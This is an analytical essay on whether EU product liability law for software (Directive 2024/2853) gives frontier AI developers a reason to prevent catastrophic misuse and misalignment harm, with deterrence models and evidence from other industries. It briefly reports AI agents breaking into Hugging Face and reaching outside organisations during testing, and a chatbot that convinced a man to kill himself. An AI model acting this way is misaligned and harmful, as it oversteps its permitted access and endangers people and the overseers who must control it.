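# Whether EU product liability for software gives frontier AI developers a reason to prevent severe harm

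## The EU directive, frontier developers and the kinds of harm at issue

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 is the European Union's law on compensation for people injured by defective products. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. Unlike its predecessor, it names software, including artificial intelligence, as a product. A company that develops an AI system can therefore owe compensation to an injured person even if nobody can show that the company was careless, and national law cannot cap the amount.

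This liability extends to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their models can injure individual users, as other products do, and could also contribute to disasters. People disagree about whether the prospect of paying damages gives these companies a reason to prevent disasters or only ordinary consumer injuries.

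Those who expect liability to prevent harm argue that a company will save money by making its product safer if it has to pay without limit for the harm the product causes, even if it was careful. During the debate over EU liability rules for AI, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, recommended strict liability for general-purpose AI for this reason. It expected strict liability to lead to safer systems and better guardrails. Several US senators have reasoned the same way about cyberattacks by rogue AI agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

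On the other side, Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, found that product liability had no measurable effect on what manufacturers invest in safety. Concern for their reputation and safety rules that apply before a product goes on sale had more effect. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts tort liability, which covers civil wrongs outside contract, as a reasonable answer to some ordinary harms, but finds it weakest as a way to govern the development of frontier models. That paper deals with American proposals under which judges and juries would decide how careful a developer should have been. Under the directive, a court examines the product rather than the company's conduct, so the objection applies only partly.

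### Severe harm, misuse and misalignment

Severe harm means many deaths or very large losses, such as those from a cyberattack that shuts every hospital in a region for a week. The death of a single user, though grave, does not meet this definition. Bertuzzi (2024), in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, described such a death in Belgium, where a man killed himself in 2023 after a chatbot convinced him to sacrifice himself to reduce his carbon footprint.

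Misuse harm comes from a person who uses a model for an attack, such as a terrorist who follows a model's guidance to grow and release a dangerous virus. Misalignment harm comes from a model that pursues a goal or takes an action its developer did not intend. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly reached outside organisations during testing.

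Both misuse and misalignment can cause minor or severe harm. A software company that suffers a break-in loses money and staff time, while the same behaviour in a chemical plant's control system could kill people. Whatever the scale of the harm, its cause matters in court, because a criminal's actions come between the developer and the victim in a misuse case, while there may be nobody but the developer to blame in a misalignment case.

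### Strict and fault-based liability

Product liability is the part of civil law that lets people claim compensation from the maker of a product that hurt them, even if they had no contract with the maker. In October 2026, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, gave the example of a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. She wanted AI companies held to the same standard, according to Soares (2026) in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*.

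Under fault-based liability, the owner of the house has to prove that the charger's manufacturer was careless, for instance that it skipped a heat test that any competent maker runs. Under strict liability, it does not matter how careful the manufacturer was. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires the owner to prove that the charger was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires.

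Strict liability applies only if the product is defective. A kitchen knife that cuts its owner's finger is not defective, since people expect knives to cut. Likewise, a developer does not owe compensation merely because its model played some part in a disaster. The claimant has to show that the model was less safe than the public could rightly expect, which is hard to determine for a general-purpose system.

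The directive also keeps the development-risk defence from 1985, which makes liability less strict. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. In Bertolini's analysis for the European Parliament, this brings fault back in with the burden of proof reversed, because the victim need not prove carelessness but the manufacturer can still win by proving that it could have done no better. For this reason, some Italian scholars and courts call the 1985 rule semi-strict.

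The defence has a demanding standard. The recitals of the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the numbered reasons that precede its articles, refer to the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the company itself knew. Even so, the defence matters more for frontier models than for chargers, because researchers keep finding behaviour in released models that nobody had predicted.

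### What changed from the 1985 directive

Lawyers long disagreed about whether "product" in the 1985 directive covered software. Bertolini's study for the European Parliament notes that doubt and adds that the directive had produced no litigation over advanced technologies. The new definition settles the question by listing software alongside electricity and raw materials. Under Recital 13, software is a product whether it is supplied on a device, through the cloud or by subscription, so a chatbot that runs entirely on its developer's servers is a product. The same recital treats a provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, and Article 4 defines the term more broadly to include anyone who develops a product.

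Under the European Union directive, a manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. This defence does not apply when the defect lies in software, including updates, that remains within the manufacturer's control. Frontier developers change their models often and usually run them on their own machines, so most of what they sell remains within their control.

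The directive does not cover free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It does apply if the software is supplied for a price, or in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If a company builds a free, non-commercial model into a commercial product, the company is liable for the model's defects, not the model's developers.

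The second limit is that recital 13 excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the meaning of "product". Bertuzzi expected AI companies to argue that a model's harmful output is also information, and to cite the EU Court of Justice's *Krone* judgment, which concerned a newspaper. He also gave reasons to doubt that this argument would work. *Krone* was a much simpler case, and it concerned a product rather than a component. A model inside another product might also count as a "related service", a digital service without which the product cannot perform one of its functions, as traffic data is for a navigation system. National courts will have to settle the point, which matters a good deal for misuse because the model's contribution may consist entirely of text.

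The abstract of *New product liability in the Age of AI* (de Boiscuille, 2026) describes the new regime as an updated version of the old one, broader in scope but with the traditional structure intact. That seems right about the basic design. The legislators extended a law written for goods to cover AI, and wrote no special rule for models that could do severe harm.

### Who has to pay

Article 8's list of liable parties begins with the manufacturer of the finished product. When a frontier developer sells a chatbot to the public under its own name, the developer is the manufacturer. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it puts its name or trademark on something another company made. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that businesses selling an AI agent under their own brand are therefore liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses.

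People often use frontier models through other companies' products, and in those cases the developer is usually the maker of a component. The directive's definition of a component covers an intangible item that is merely "inter-connected" with a product, which fits a model that an app calls over the internet. The component maker is liable if the component made the app defective and the app's manufacturer integrated the component or agreed to its integration. In Bertuzzi's example, an AI model in a car's driving system causes the car to hit someone, and a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic is liable alongside the carmaker.

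The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the car or from the carmaker's instructions. It can also argue that another company substantially modified the model outside its control and then supplied the result, which would make that company a manufacturer itself. Bertuzzi points out that this argument is difficult to make if the model still receives updates from its developer, because it then remains under the developer's control. The US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform objected to this notion of control, arguing that others can deploy software in many ways and that its features depend on how they use it.

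A manufacturer also has a defence if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A developer could raise this defence when a model causes harm during testing. Stanciuc describes a proposal by Van Sparrentak for a liability act that would also cover testing and development.

Several frontier developers have their headquarters outside the EU, and an injured person in the EU may struggle to enforce a judgment against them abroad. Article 8 therefore also allows claims against companies in the EU. The importer, meaning whoever places a product from a non-EU country on the EU market, is liable. So is the manufacturer's authorised representative, a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to act for it. Companies that warehouse and dispatch goods are liable only if there is neither an importer nor an authorised representative in the EU. A distributor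 is liable if no other responsible company in the EU can be found and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

These rules suit physical goods better than AI models. A developer that serves Europeans directly over the internet may have no separate importer, so only the developer and its representative, if it has one, could be held liable. The foreign manufacturer stays liable in every case.

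### When several companies are liable

If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, which means the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. Suppose a defective model makes a start-up's medical app defective, patients die, and a court sets the damages at €10 million. If the start-up has only €200,000, the families can claim the entire €10 million from the model's developer. Neither company can use its contract with the other to reduce what it owes the families.

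A wealthy developer is thus an attractive defendant, which strengthens the case that liability gives developers a reason to prevent severe harm. That case is weaker if contracts shift the burden to other companies. Under national law, a company that compensates victims may seek a contribution from others that are liable, but the directive expressly lets micro and small software firms agree with the company that integrates their software to waive that right. Frontier developers are far too large to use that provision, but Bertuzzi reported that they could ask their business customers for a similar waiver in licence agreements. If such waivers became common and courts upheld them, an app company that had paid the victims could not recover the money from the developer whose model was at fault. CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* says that small businesses and citizens who adopt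 AI already absorb most of the risk.

Under Article 13, a manufacturer remains fully liable when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who exploits a security flaw. The victim's own fault, however, can reduce the award.

### National claims and the directive's aims

Article 2(4) preserves injured people's claims under national law that rest on a contract or on grounds other than a product's defectiveness. The most important of these are ordinary fault-based claims. For example, the families of people who died in an attack could argue that a developer released a model carelessly after its own tests had revealed the danger. They would have to prove the carelessness, but national law may compensate losses that the directive leaves out, which covers little beyond death, injury, and damage to property and private data. A separate AI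 Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* record.

Member states have less freedom over liability for defects. Article 3 bars them from setting stricter or more lenient rules than the directive's unless the directive provides otherwise, so a government that wanted a tougher general rule for frontier models would need to base it on other legal grounds.

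The directive's aims, set out in Article 1, are a well-functioning internal market and a high level of protection for consumers and other natural persons (people, as opposed to companies). The recitals also refer to undistorted competition, a fair division of the risks of modern technology, and an expectation that the reform will encourage the uptake of AI. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* page describes the purpose since 1985 as a fair balance between consumers and producers.

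Preventing catastrophes is not among these aims, and the legislators did not design the directive around severe harm. The only kind of disaster they named was the nuclear accident, which they left to international conventions wherever those already govern liability. A law can still deter harm that its drafters did not have in mind, and Bertolini's study for the European Parliament counts safer products among the purposes of the 1985 directive.

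## How liability is meant to change design choices, and its record in other industries

The expectation that liability makes products safer comes from the economic analysis of accidents. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, gave an early version of this analysis in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which looked for the rules that minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, then compared the incentives that strict and fault-based liability give people to reduce accident losses.

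### The model of deterrence

Suppose a frontier developer is deciding how much to spend to stop its model from helping someone grow a dangerous virus. It could remove virology papers from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or pay staff to look for suspicious accounts. Economists call the amount of precaution the level of care, x. Care costs the developer c(x) and lowers p(x), the probability of a disaster that would cause a total loss of H. Developers usually take the most cost-effective precautions first, so each further euro lowers the probability by less.

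Society bears both the cost of the precautions and the loss from the disaster, so the best level of care is the one that minimises

c(x) + p(x)H

At that level, the last euro spent on care prevents exactly one euro of expected loss. If the developer spent less, another euro would prevent more than a euro of expected loss, and if it spent more, some of the money would prevent less loss than it cost.

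A developer that never pays for the harm minimises c(x) alone, so the law gives it no reason to spend anything on care. Under strict liability with full compensation, the developer pays H whenever the disaster happens. Its expected costs are then also c(x) + p(x)H, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society even if it considers only its own finances.

Under fault-based liability, the developer pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires the level that is best for society, the developer will normally meet it, because doing so is cheaper than paying for a disaster. In theory, this leads to the same precautions as strict liability, but the court needs to know different things under each rule. A judge applying a fault rule has to decide how much virology the developer should have removed from its training data. Under pure strict liability, the developer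 makes that decision and the judge only has to measure the loss.

Shavell's comparison relies on the strong assumptions that a 1% chance of losing €100 million worries people exactly as much as a certain loss of €1 million, and that the legal system costs nothing to run. The result also depends on courts always awarding the whole of H.

When several people could have prevented a harm, Calabresi proposed putting the cost on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. In a misuse case, that would seem to be the attacker, who could avoid the harm by not attacking, but few terrorists can pay for a disaster, and the prospect of damages is unlikely to deter them. Hay and Spier (2005) studied products whose users harm other people and cannot pay for it. They found that it can be best to make the manufacturer pay what the users cannot, according to the summary in *When does product liability risk chill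 innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019). Liability for users alone may still work better if users differ a lot from one another or know things about themselves that the manufacturer does not. Both conditions seem to hold for a chatbot with millions of users, only a few of whom mean harm, so the theory gives only qualified support to developer liability for misuse.

### How much of the loss reaches the developer

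In practice, a developer pays for only part of H. A simple formula gives the expected size of that part:

share of H that reaches the developer = d × q × min(sH, A) / H

The compensable share, s, is the fraction of the total loss for which the directive grants compensation, so victims could claim at most sH. A stands for the assets, including insurance, from which they could collect. The formula uses the smaller of sH and A because a company cannot pay more than it has. The chance that victims bring a claim and win it is q, and d is a discount for delay. A payment due in eight years costs a company less than the same payment today because it can invest the money in the meantime.

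The values in this table are illustrative and do not describe any actual company or disaster.

| | Severe harm | Injury to one user |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss (H) | €50 billion | €1 million |
| Compensable share (s) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Assets within reach (A) | €20 billion | €20 billion |
| Chance of a successful claim (q) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Time until payment | 8 years | 4 years |
| Discount for delay at 8% a year (d) | 0.54 | 0.74 |
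| Expected payment in today's money | about €2.4 billion | about €130,000 |
| Share that reaches the developer | about 5% | about 13% |

Although a payment of €2.4 billion would hurt any company, a developer's financial reason to add a particular safeguard depends on how much liability that safeguard saves. Suppose a safeguard costs €5 million and lowers the probability of the €50 billion disaster by one in a thousand. It prevents €50 million of expected loss, ten times its cost, but the developer saves only about €2.4 million in expected liability and so has no financial reason to buy it. If a different €5 million safeguard prevented fifty injuries that would each have cost €1 million, society would also save €50 million, but the developer would save about €6.6 million, more than the safeguard costs.

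A developer that bears only a small share of the loss can leave much of the risk in place. Suppose the disaster starts with a probability of 5% and every additional €10 million spent on precautions halves it. Society would do best if the developer spent about €74 million, cutting the probability to roughly 0.03%. A developer that bears 5% of the loss would spend only about €31 million, leaving a probability of roughly 0.6%, about twenty times as high. When precautions reduce risk in this way, the remaining risk is inversely proportional to the developer's share of the loss.

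In the table, the developer's assets exceed the €15 billion that victims of the disaster could claim. If the total loss were €200 billion, they could claim €60 billion but collect at most €20 billion, and the developer's share would drop to 1.6%. The developer is judgment-proof for claims beyond its assets, so a still larger disaster would cost it nothing more.

Delay matters less if courts add interest. With interest at 8% from the day of the harm, d would be 1, and the shares would rise to 9% for the disaster and 18% for the single injury. But American courts do not always award interest for the period before judgment, according to *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010). The paper also cites a study of American medical malpractice claims in which the average time from injury to closure was five years, so the delays in the table are plausible.

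The formula omits two other costs that give the developer further reason to prevent harm. The first is its own legal fees. Polinsky and Shavell report that for every dollar American victims of product accidents receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs. The second is lost sales, since a harmful product can drive customers away whether or not anyone sues.

### Why strict liability also affects release

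The harm a model causes depends on how many people use it as well as on how safe it is. A developer can keep a model for internal use, offer it to a few hundred laboratories, or open it to everyone. Economists call the extent of use the level of activity, as distinct from the level of care taken to make the model safe.

Under fault-based liability, a developer that has taken the care the court requires owes nothing for the harm that still occurs, so it can ignore that harm when deciding how widely to release a model. Under strict liability, it must also pay for harm that reasonable precautions would not have prevented, so a wider release is profitable only if the extra revenue covers the added compensation.

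Suppose a developer has built a biology assistant with every reasonable safeguard. It expects to earn €30 million by opening the assistant to the public, but a small remaining risk of disaster carries an expected loss of €50 million. Leaving aside any benefit to users beyond what they pay, society would be €20 million better off without the release. Under fault-based liability, the developer releases the assistant and keeps the €30 million. Under strict liability with full compensation, it would expect to lose €20 million, so it holds the assistant back or offers it only to laboratories it trusts. But if the developer would have to pay only 5% of the loss, its expected liability falls to €2.5 million and it releases the assistant.

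The directive will probably affect release decisions less than pure strict liability would, because a developer owes nothing for harm from a model that was not defective. If the biology assistant was as safe as the public could rightly expect, the developer would not have to pay for harm it still caused, just as under a fault rule. American law is similar. *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010) points to a large literature that finds little difference between a defect in a product's design or warnings and fault by its maker. The directive has its own definition of defect, and European courts may distinguish defect from fault more sharply.

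Companies can also repair software after release. A 2012 economic model by Chen and Hua considers companies that can either invest in safety before a sale or fix problems afterwards. According to *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), investment before the sale first fell and then rose as liability increased. Moderate liability can thus encourage a company to sell first and repair later. That may be a reasonable strategy for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, since the developer can change it after the first complaints, but it does not work for an AI model whose first serious failure is the release of a virus.

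### Liability and innovation

Critics of product liability have long argued that it discourages companies from developing new products. The economist Michael Porter wrote in 1990 that American product liability was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". European business groups raised similar objections when the EU began to revise its product liability directive.

The evidence on innovation is more favourable to liability than Porter's remark suggests. Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large American companies in the 1980s and, according to Galasso and Luo's summary, found that those spending more on liability insurance also tended to spend a larger share of their resources on research and development. Their explanation was that liability raises the cost of new products but also rewards research into safer ones. A comparison of companies at one point in time cannot prove this,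 because companies with novel and risky products might have high insurance bills and large research budgets for unrelated reasons.

Galasso and Luo's own 2017 study provides better evidence of cause and effect. Some American states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, while others did not. Patenting of medical devices then fell significantly in the states that had reduced liability. Doctors who risk a lawsuit seem to want devices that prevent injuries, and manufacturers seem to respond to this demand.

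In a 2024 working paper, Galasso and Luo studied what happens to companies once people sue them, which neither of the previous two studies shows. They matched large groups of product liability lawsuits against 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020 with the companies' applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell new devices. While a group of lawsuits was under way, about seven years on average, the company being sued was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new product in the same category. Competitors in that category also introduced fewer products, though the decline was smaller.

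The slowdown did not spread to other categories, even technically similar ones, and it ended soon after the litigation did. Patenting did not slow, which suggests that the companies continued their research but waited to sell the results. They may have waited partly because an improved design can serve as evidence that the original was defective. Lawyers therefore advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit. If AI developers received the same advice, litigation could delay a safety fix that users need immediately.

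The devices that companies introduced during and after the litigation were safer than the earlier ones. Galasso and Luo measured safety by how often reports of problems with a device involved death or injury, and they also looked at whether the companies' patents dealt with safety. This is some of the most direct evidence that product liability can change a design. But these companies had already faced years of lawsuits, so it is weaker evidence on whether the prospect of a first lawsuit has the same effect.

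The working paper also found that regulation affects how often people sue. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA kept reports of problems with about 100 categories of device in a collection it never made public. Galasso and Luo used this collection to show that the availability of public information substantially affects the likelihood of litigation. In 2008, the US Supreme Court ruled that federal approval under the strictest procedure protects a device from claims under state law, and litigation over such devices dropped. In the formula, both public information and legal exemptions change q.

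Publicity can affect design without a court judgment. In 2021, Galasso and Luo studied what happened after the mass media reported on accidents with CT scanners, which use radiation to make images of the body. According to the summary in their 2024 paper, innovation increased across the industry, especially in features that reduce the risk from radiation. Hospitals presumably wanted safer scanners after the news, and manufacturers supplied them. This shows that companies respond when customers learn about a danger, but it does not show that liability was the cause.

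### When a supplier leaves the market

Liability reduced innovation in medical implants, according to Galasso and Luo. In the 1970s and 1980s, large chemical companies such as DuPont sold the materials for many implants and left device makers to ensure that the implants were safe. Then a series of jaw implants failed. Vitek, the leading manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1990, and many of its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the material and could afford to pay. Silicone suppliers faced many lawsuits after a leading maker of breast implants also went bankrupt. Suppliers of both materials began to withdraw from the implant market.

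Galasso and Luo compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants so that those products' failures would not distort the result. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990, but patenting for implants then fell by 36% relative to other devices. The decline was significant even in comparison with foreign implant makers, which had better access to foreign suppliers. DuPont's own research on polymers did not suffer, since implants accounted for only a small part of its sales.

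In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability if they had no part in designing or producing the implant. Patenting for implants began to recover gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the devices lost in the meantime cost society at least $4.1 billion a year. They do not subtract any benefit to patients from fewer faulty implants, so the net cost could be lower.

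A frontier developer whose model runs inside other companies' products is in a similar position to DuPont. It sells one general-purpose input to many industries, and some of its customers are start-ups that would go bankrupt after a serious accident. Galasso and Luo name artificial intelligence and robotics as fields where large suppliers may avoid the riskiest uses. A developer could, for example, refuse to let customers run its model in the control systems of chemical plants. Such refusals would prevent some misalignment harm, but they would also keep some useful products from being built. They would do much less to prevent misuse harm, because an attacker can use an ordinary subscription, and a developer that stopped selling subscriptions would give up much of its business.

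Customers may also become less careful if the supplier carries the liability. Helland and colleagues (2018) studied American states that shifted liability from doctors towards drug companies. They argued that this shift can increase sales of a potentially harmful drug in a small state if the company cannot raise the price in that state alone. Doctors have less to fear from prescribing the drug, and patients pay no more for it. The EU is a much larger market than one American state, so developers could more easily charge a separate price there. Still, a company that builds a medical app might test it less thoroughly if it expects the model's developer to pay for any injuries.

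Courts may also treat new dangers more harshly than familiar ones. In a 1999 experiment by Viscusi, judges preferred older products with well-known hazards to new products with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* raises the same concern and concludes that the real liability system does not match the idealised one, in which companies arrive at the right level of safety. Such a bias could make developers more cautious about releasing powerful models, but it could also discourage them from using a new safety technique that might fail in an unfamiliar way.

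### Liability and accident rates

Patents and new products are only indirect signs of safety. A few researchers have studied accidents themselves, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, when American product liability expanded quickly. Polinsky and Shavell reviewed these studies and found none in which more liability led to a measurable fall in accidents.

The best-documented case is general aviation, which covers small private and business aircraft. Manufacturers' costs for defending and paying claims rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Robert Martin compared the twenty years before strict liability applied to these manufacturers with the twenty years after. The fatal accident rate fell in both periods, but more slowly under strict liability. Andrew Craig also found no sign that the lawsuits had made flying safer. These comparisons are weak evidence, because the easiest improvements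 may have come first, and regulation and other influences on safety changed over the same decades.

Nelson and Drews (2008) concluded that strict liability had increased the accident rate in general aviation. Liability made new aircraft more expensive, so people bought fewer of them and kept flying older, more dangerous ones. Congress had limited this liability in 1994 by barring claims against manufacturers for accidents involving aircraft over a certain age, generally 18 years. An AI developer can replace the old version of a hosted model for every user at once, so liability is less likely to keep people using older, more dangerous versions. It could have that effect with models that people run on their own computers.

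John Graham compared the growth of litigation with deaths on American roads between 1950 and 1988 and found that litigation had no statistically significant effect on deaths. He also examined five car safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, which tended to explode in crashes. Liability often contributed to improvements and sometimes sped them up, but Graham did not consider it necessary in any of the five cases. Manufacturers responded mainly to bad publicity and regulators.

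Richard Manning studied the childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Its manufacturers faced an average of two lawsuits a year from 1978 to 1980 and 217 a year from 1985 to 1987, while the vaccine remained essentially the same.

All of these studies are American. Goldberg and Zipursky note that liability for injuries has been more prominent in the United States than in other industrialised countries, at least since the Second World War. If expensive litigation there had little effect on accidents, similar rules in a less litigious country would probably not have a larger effect. A 2003 report for the European Commission by the law firm Lovells noted a clear increase in product liability claims in the EU over the previous ten years, but the number of claims does not measure product safety.

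The studies also concern harms that happen often enough to count, such as road deaths, which researchers can compare before and after a change in the law. Researchers cannot make that comparison for a disaster that has never happened. Evidence about cars and implants is therefore most directly relevant to injuries to individual users, such as those behind the current lawsuits over chatbots. Predictions about severe harm have to rely more on theory and on how closely AI developers' circumstances resemble those of the industries studied.

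### Whether markets and regulators already do enough

Polinsky and Shavell explain the weak results by arguing that manufacturers would often make their products safe even if nobody could sue them, because customers avoid dangerous products and regulators ban them. Liability makes a difference only where it leads a company to take precautions it would not otherwise have taken.

Customers can react strongly when a product seems unsafe. Odwalla, an American juice company, lost 90% of its sales in 1996 after contaminated juice killed one person and made more than sixty others ill. Audi's American sales fell by 69% in the 1980s after reports that its cars accelerated on their own, although the cars may not have had a mechanical fault. Customers can also reward safety. Cirrus became the leading seller of four-seat, single-engine aircraft in large part because its planes carry a parachute that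 can lower the whole plane to the ground.

Polinsky and Shavell expect such pressure to be strongest for widely sold products, because journalists and regulators pay more attention to them. It is weaker when harm is rare, difficult to trace to the product, or slow to appear. They give the example of a lawnmower shield that stops stones from flying out. If neither customers nor regulators understand its value, the threat of a lawsuit may persuade the manufacturer to fit it. But they add that a court may overlook the shield too, because it lacks the same information.

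They weigh this limited benefit against the cost of the system. One survey found that American victims receive 46 cents of every dollar that defendants pay. In asbestos cases, the figure was between 37 and 42 cents. They conclude that product liability is often not worth its cost for products that customers and regulators already watch closely.

Goldberg and Zipursky reply that the evidence is too thin for this conclusion. Only a few studies exist, they rely on rough measures, and two of the three main products, aircraft and vaccines, are unusual. Aircraft manufacturers would try to prevent crashes under any law, because an aircraft that crashes does not do its job, while biology and regulation limit how much anyone can change a vaccine. Goldberg and Zipursky also cite research that Polinsky and Shavell set aside. In 1983, George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed executives of large companies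 and found that product liability influenced design decisions more than regulation or reputation did, but that the executives often could not tell from the lawsuits what they were supposed to change.

A more fundamental objection is that the accident studies measure what happened when courts stopped requiring proof of fault and required only proof of a defect. Injured Americans could already sue careless manufacturers before that change, and Goldberg and Zipursky point out that none of the studies shows how safe products would be if nobody could sue. This weakens the case against liability in general, but it makes the studies more relevant to the directive. National law already allows fault-based claims, and the directive mainly adds liability without proof of fault, the kind of change for which researchers found no effect on accidents.

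Goldberg and Zipursky also doubt that one can separate liability from markets and regulation. A lawsuit may reveal documents that journalists and regulators need, and news about injuries can lead to more lawsuits. Customers may also learn about a defect too late. Defective Firestone tires probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the manufacturer recalled them. Much of what outsiders would want to know about frontier AI is in developers' internal test results, so a lawsuit that forced a developer to disclose them could matter even if the victims lost.

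In their rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell deny that they proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products. They argue that comparing the fault rule with the stricter defect rule is still informative. If the fault rule led companies to take the precautions that a court could check, the defect rule should have led them to take further precautions that a court would miss, such as cooling glass bottles at the right speed so that they do not crack later. Accident rates should then have fallen, but the studies did not detect a fall. They also quote Graham's judgment that any benefit for car safety was "too small and subtle to be detected".

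Polinsky and Shavell add that their critics cite no study showing that product liability reduced accident rates, which was a strong point in 2010. Galasso and Luo later found that medical devices became safer after litigation. This provides some of the missing evidence, but it concerns the safety of new devices rather than the total number of accidents. The record suggests that strict liability can improve particular products and speed up changes that publicity and regulation also encourage, but it gives little support to the idea that strict liability alone makes a whole industry much safer.

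Polinsky and Shavell themselves consider the case for liability stronger when a product hurts people who are not its customers. They call these people strangers and give the example of a pizza parlour. The parlour loses business if its pizzas cause food poisoning, but people keep buying the pizza if its delivery drivers hit pedestrians. It therefore has little reason to hire better drivers unless it has to pay for the injuries. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* caused one of the worst oil spills in American history in 1989, Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the spill to $23.6 billion in the next.

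The victims of a severe harm from AI would mostly be strangers in this sense. If a terrorist consulted a chatbot and then caused an epidemic, the people who died might never have used the chatbot. Its paying customers would be in no more danger than anyone else, so they would have no selfish reason to cancel their subscriptions. Polinsky and Shavell's doubts about product liability therefore apply mainly to injuries among a developer's own users, and their reasoning supports liability for disasters.

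Customers sometimes leave a company because of a crime that someone else committed. In 1982, seven people died after taking poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, and the brand's market share fell from 35% to 5%. The manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, introduced packaging that was harder to tamper with and gave away coupons, and the share recovered to 24%. Goldberg and Zipursky object that this was a case of criminal misconduct rather than of an unsafe product, but that makes it a closer parallel to harm from the misuse of an AI model. Tylenol's customers, however, feared for their own lives. A developer whose model had helped an attacker might lose customers who were disgusted or afraid of bad publicity, but the loss of sales might not be as large as the one that led Johnson & Johnson to change its packaging.

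## How much of a severe loss can be claimed

Victims who never used a model depend on claims for compensation, but under the directive they can claim for only part of the losses a disaster causes. This compensable share, s in the formula for expected liability, depends on who suffered the loss, what kind of loss it was and how much national courts award for it.

### Who can claim, and for what

Article 5 of the European Union directive gives a right to compensation to any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product. A company, university or city has no claim of its own, however much it loses. Article 6 limits compensation to certain kinds of damage.

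Claims can cover death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), such damage means a certified condition that affects the victim's general state of health and could require treatment. A survivor of an attack could therefore claim for diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder, but not for ordinary fear.

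Owners can claim for damage to property unless they used it exclusively for professional purposes. A plumber whose van burns out can claim if she also drove it to the supermarket, but not if she used it only for work. No one can claim for damage to the defective product itself, or to a larger product damaged by one of its own defective components. If a faulty AI model built into a car causes a crash, the owner cannot claim for the car, but a pedestrian hit by it can claim for a broken leg.

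The rule for data is stricter, because any professional use of the data rules out compensation. If an AI agent wipes the plumber's laptop, she can claim for her family photos but not for her invoices or an address book she uses both at home and at work. The recitals justify this by the risk of too many lawsuits. She also has no material loss if she can restore the photos from a backup for free.

Within these categories, compensation covers all resulting material losses, such as medical bills, funeral costs, lost income and the cost of recovering data. It covers pain and suffering only as far as national law allows.

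### Losses outside the directive

Pure economic loss is money that someone loses without any injury to their body, property or data. Recital 24 of the directive states that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination should not by themselves trigger liability. During an epidemic, for example, a waiter who catches the disease can claim the wages he loses while he is ill, but a healthy waiter who loses his job because the restaurant closes cannot claim his. If an AI agent publishes people's medical records, they have no claim under the directive for the leak itself, though one of them might have a claim for a depressive illness that it caused. Data protection law has its own rules on compensation.

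Purely financial losses from AI agents are already a practical concern. In autumn 2026, three large American banks warned customers that they could be liable for their agents' mistakes, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026). ActuIA dates JPMorgan's warning to 13 October. A European whose agent sends €5,000 to the wrong account is a natural person who has lost money, but Article 6 does not list this kind of loss.

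In a severe event, the excluded losses could be very large. If an agent shut down the networks of several thousand companies, most of the cost would come from lost production and rebuilding systems. Hugging Face, for example, could not use the directive to recover its losses from the break-in by OpenAI's agents. After a biological attack, the excluded losses would include what governments spent on field hospitals, contact tracing and vaccines for healthy people, and what shops and airlines lost as customers stayed away. Some damage has no obvious price. If an agent corrupted a land registry or an election count, the worst result might be a loss of public trust in the institution, for which nobody could claim.

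An argument for leaving companies out applies only to the developer's customers and partners. A business that buys access to a model can negotiate over who bears the losses and can insure itself, which an injured child cannot do. A factory that has never dealt with the developer has no contract in which to settle who bears the losses, so its position resembles that of an injured pedestrian.

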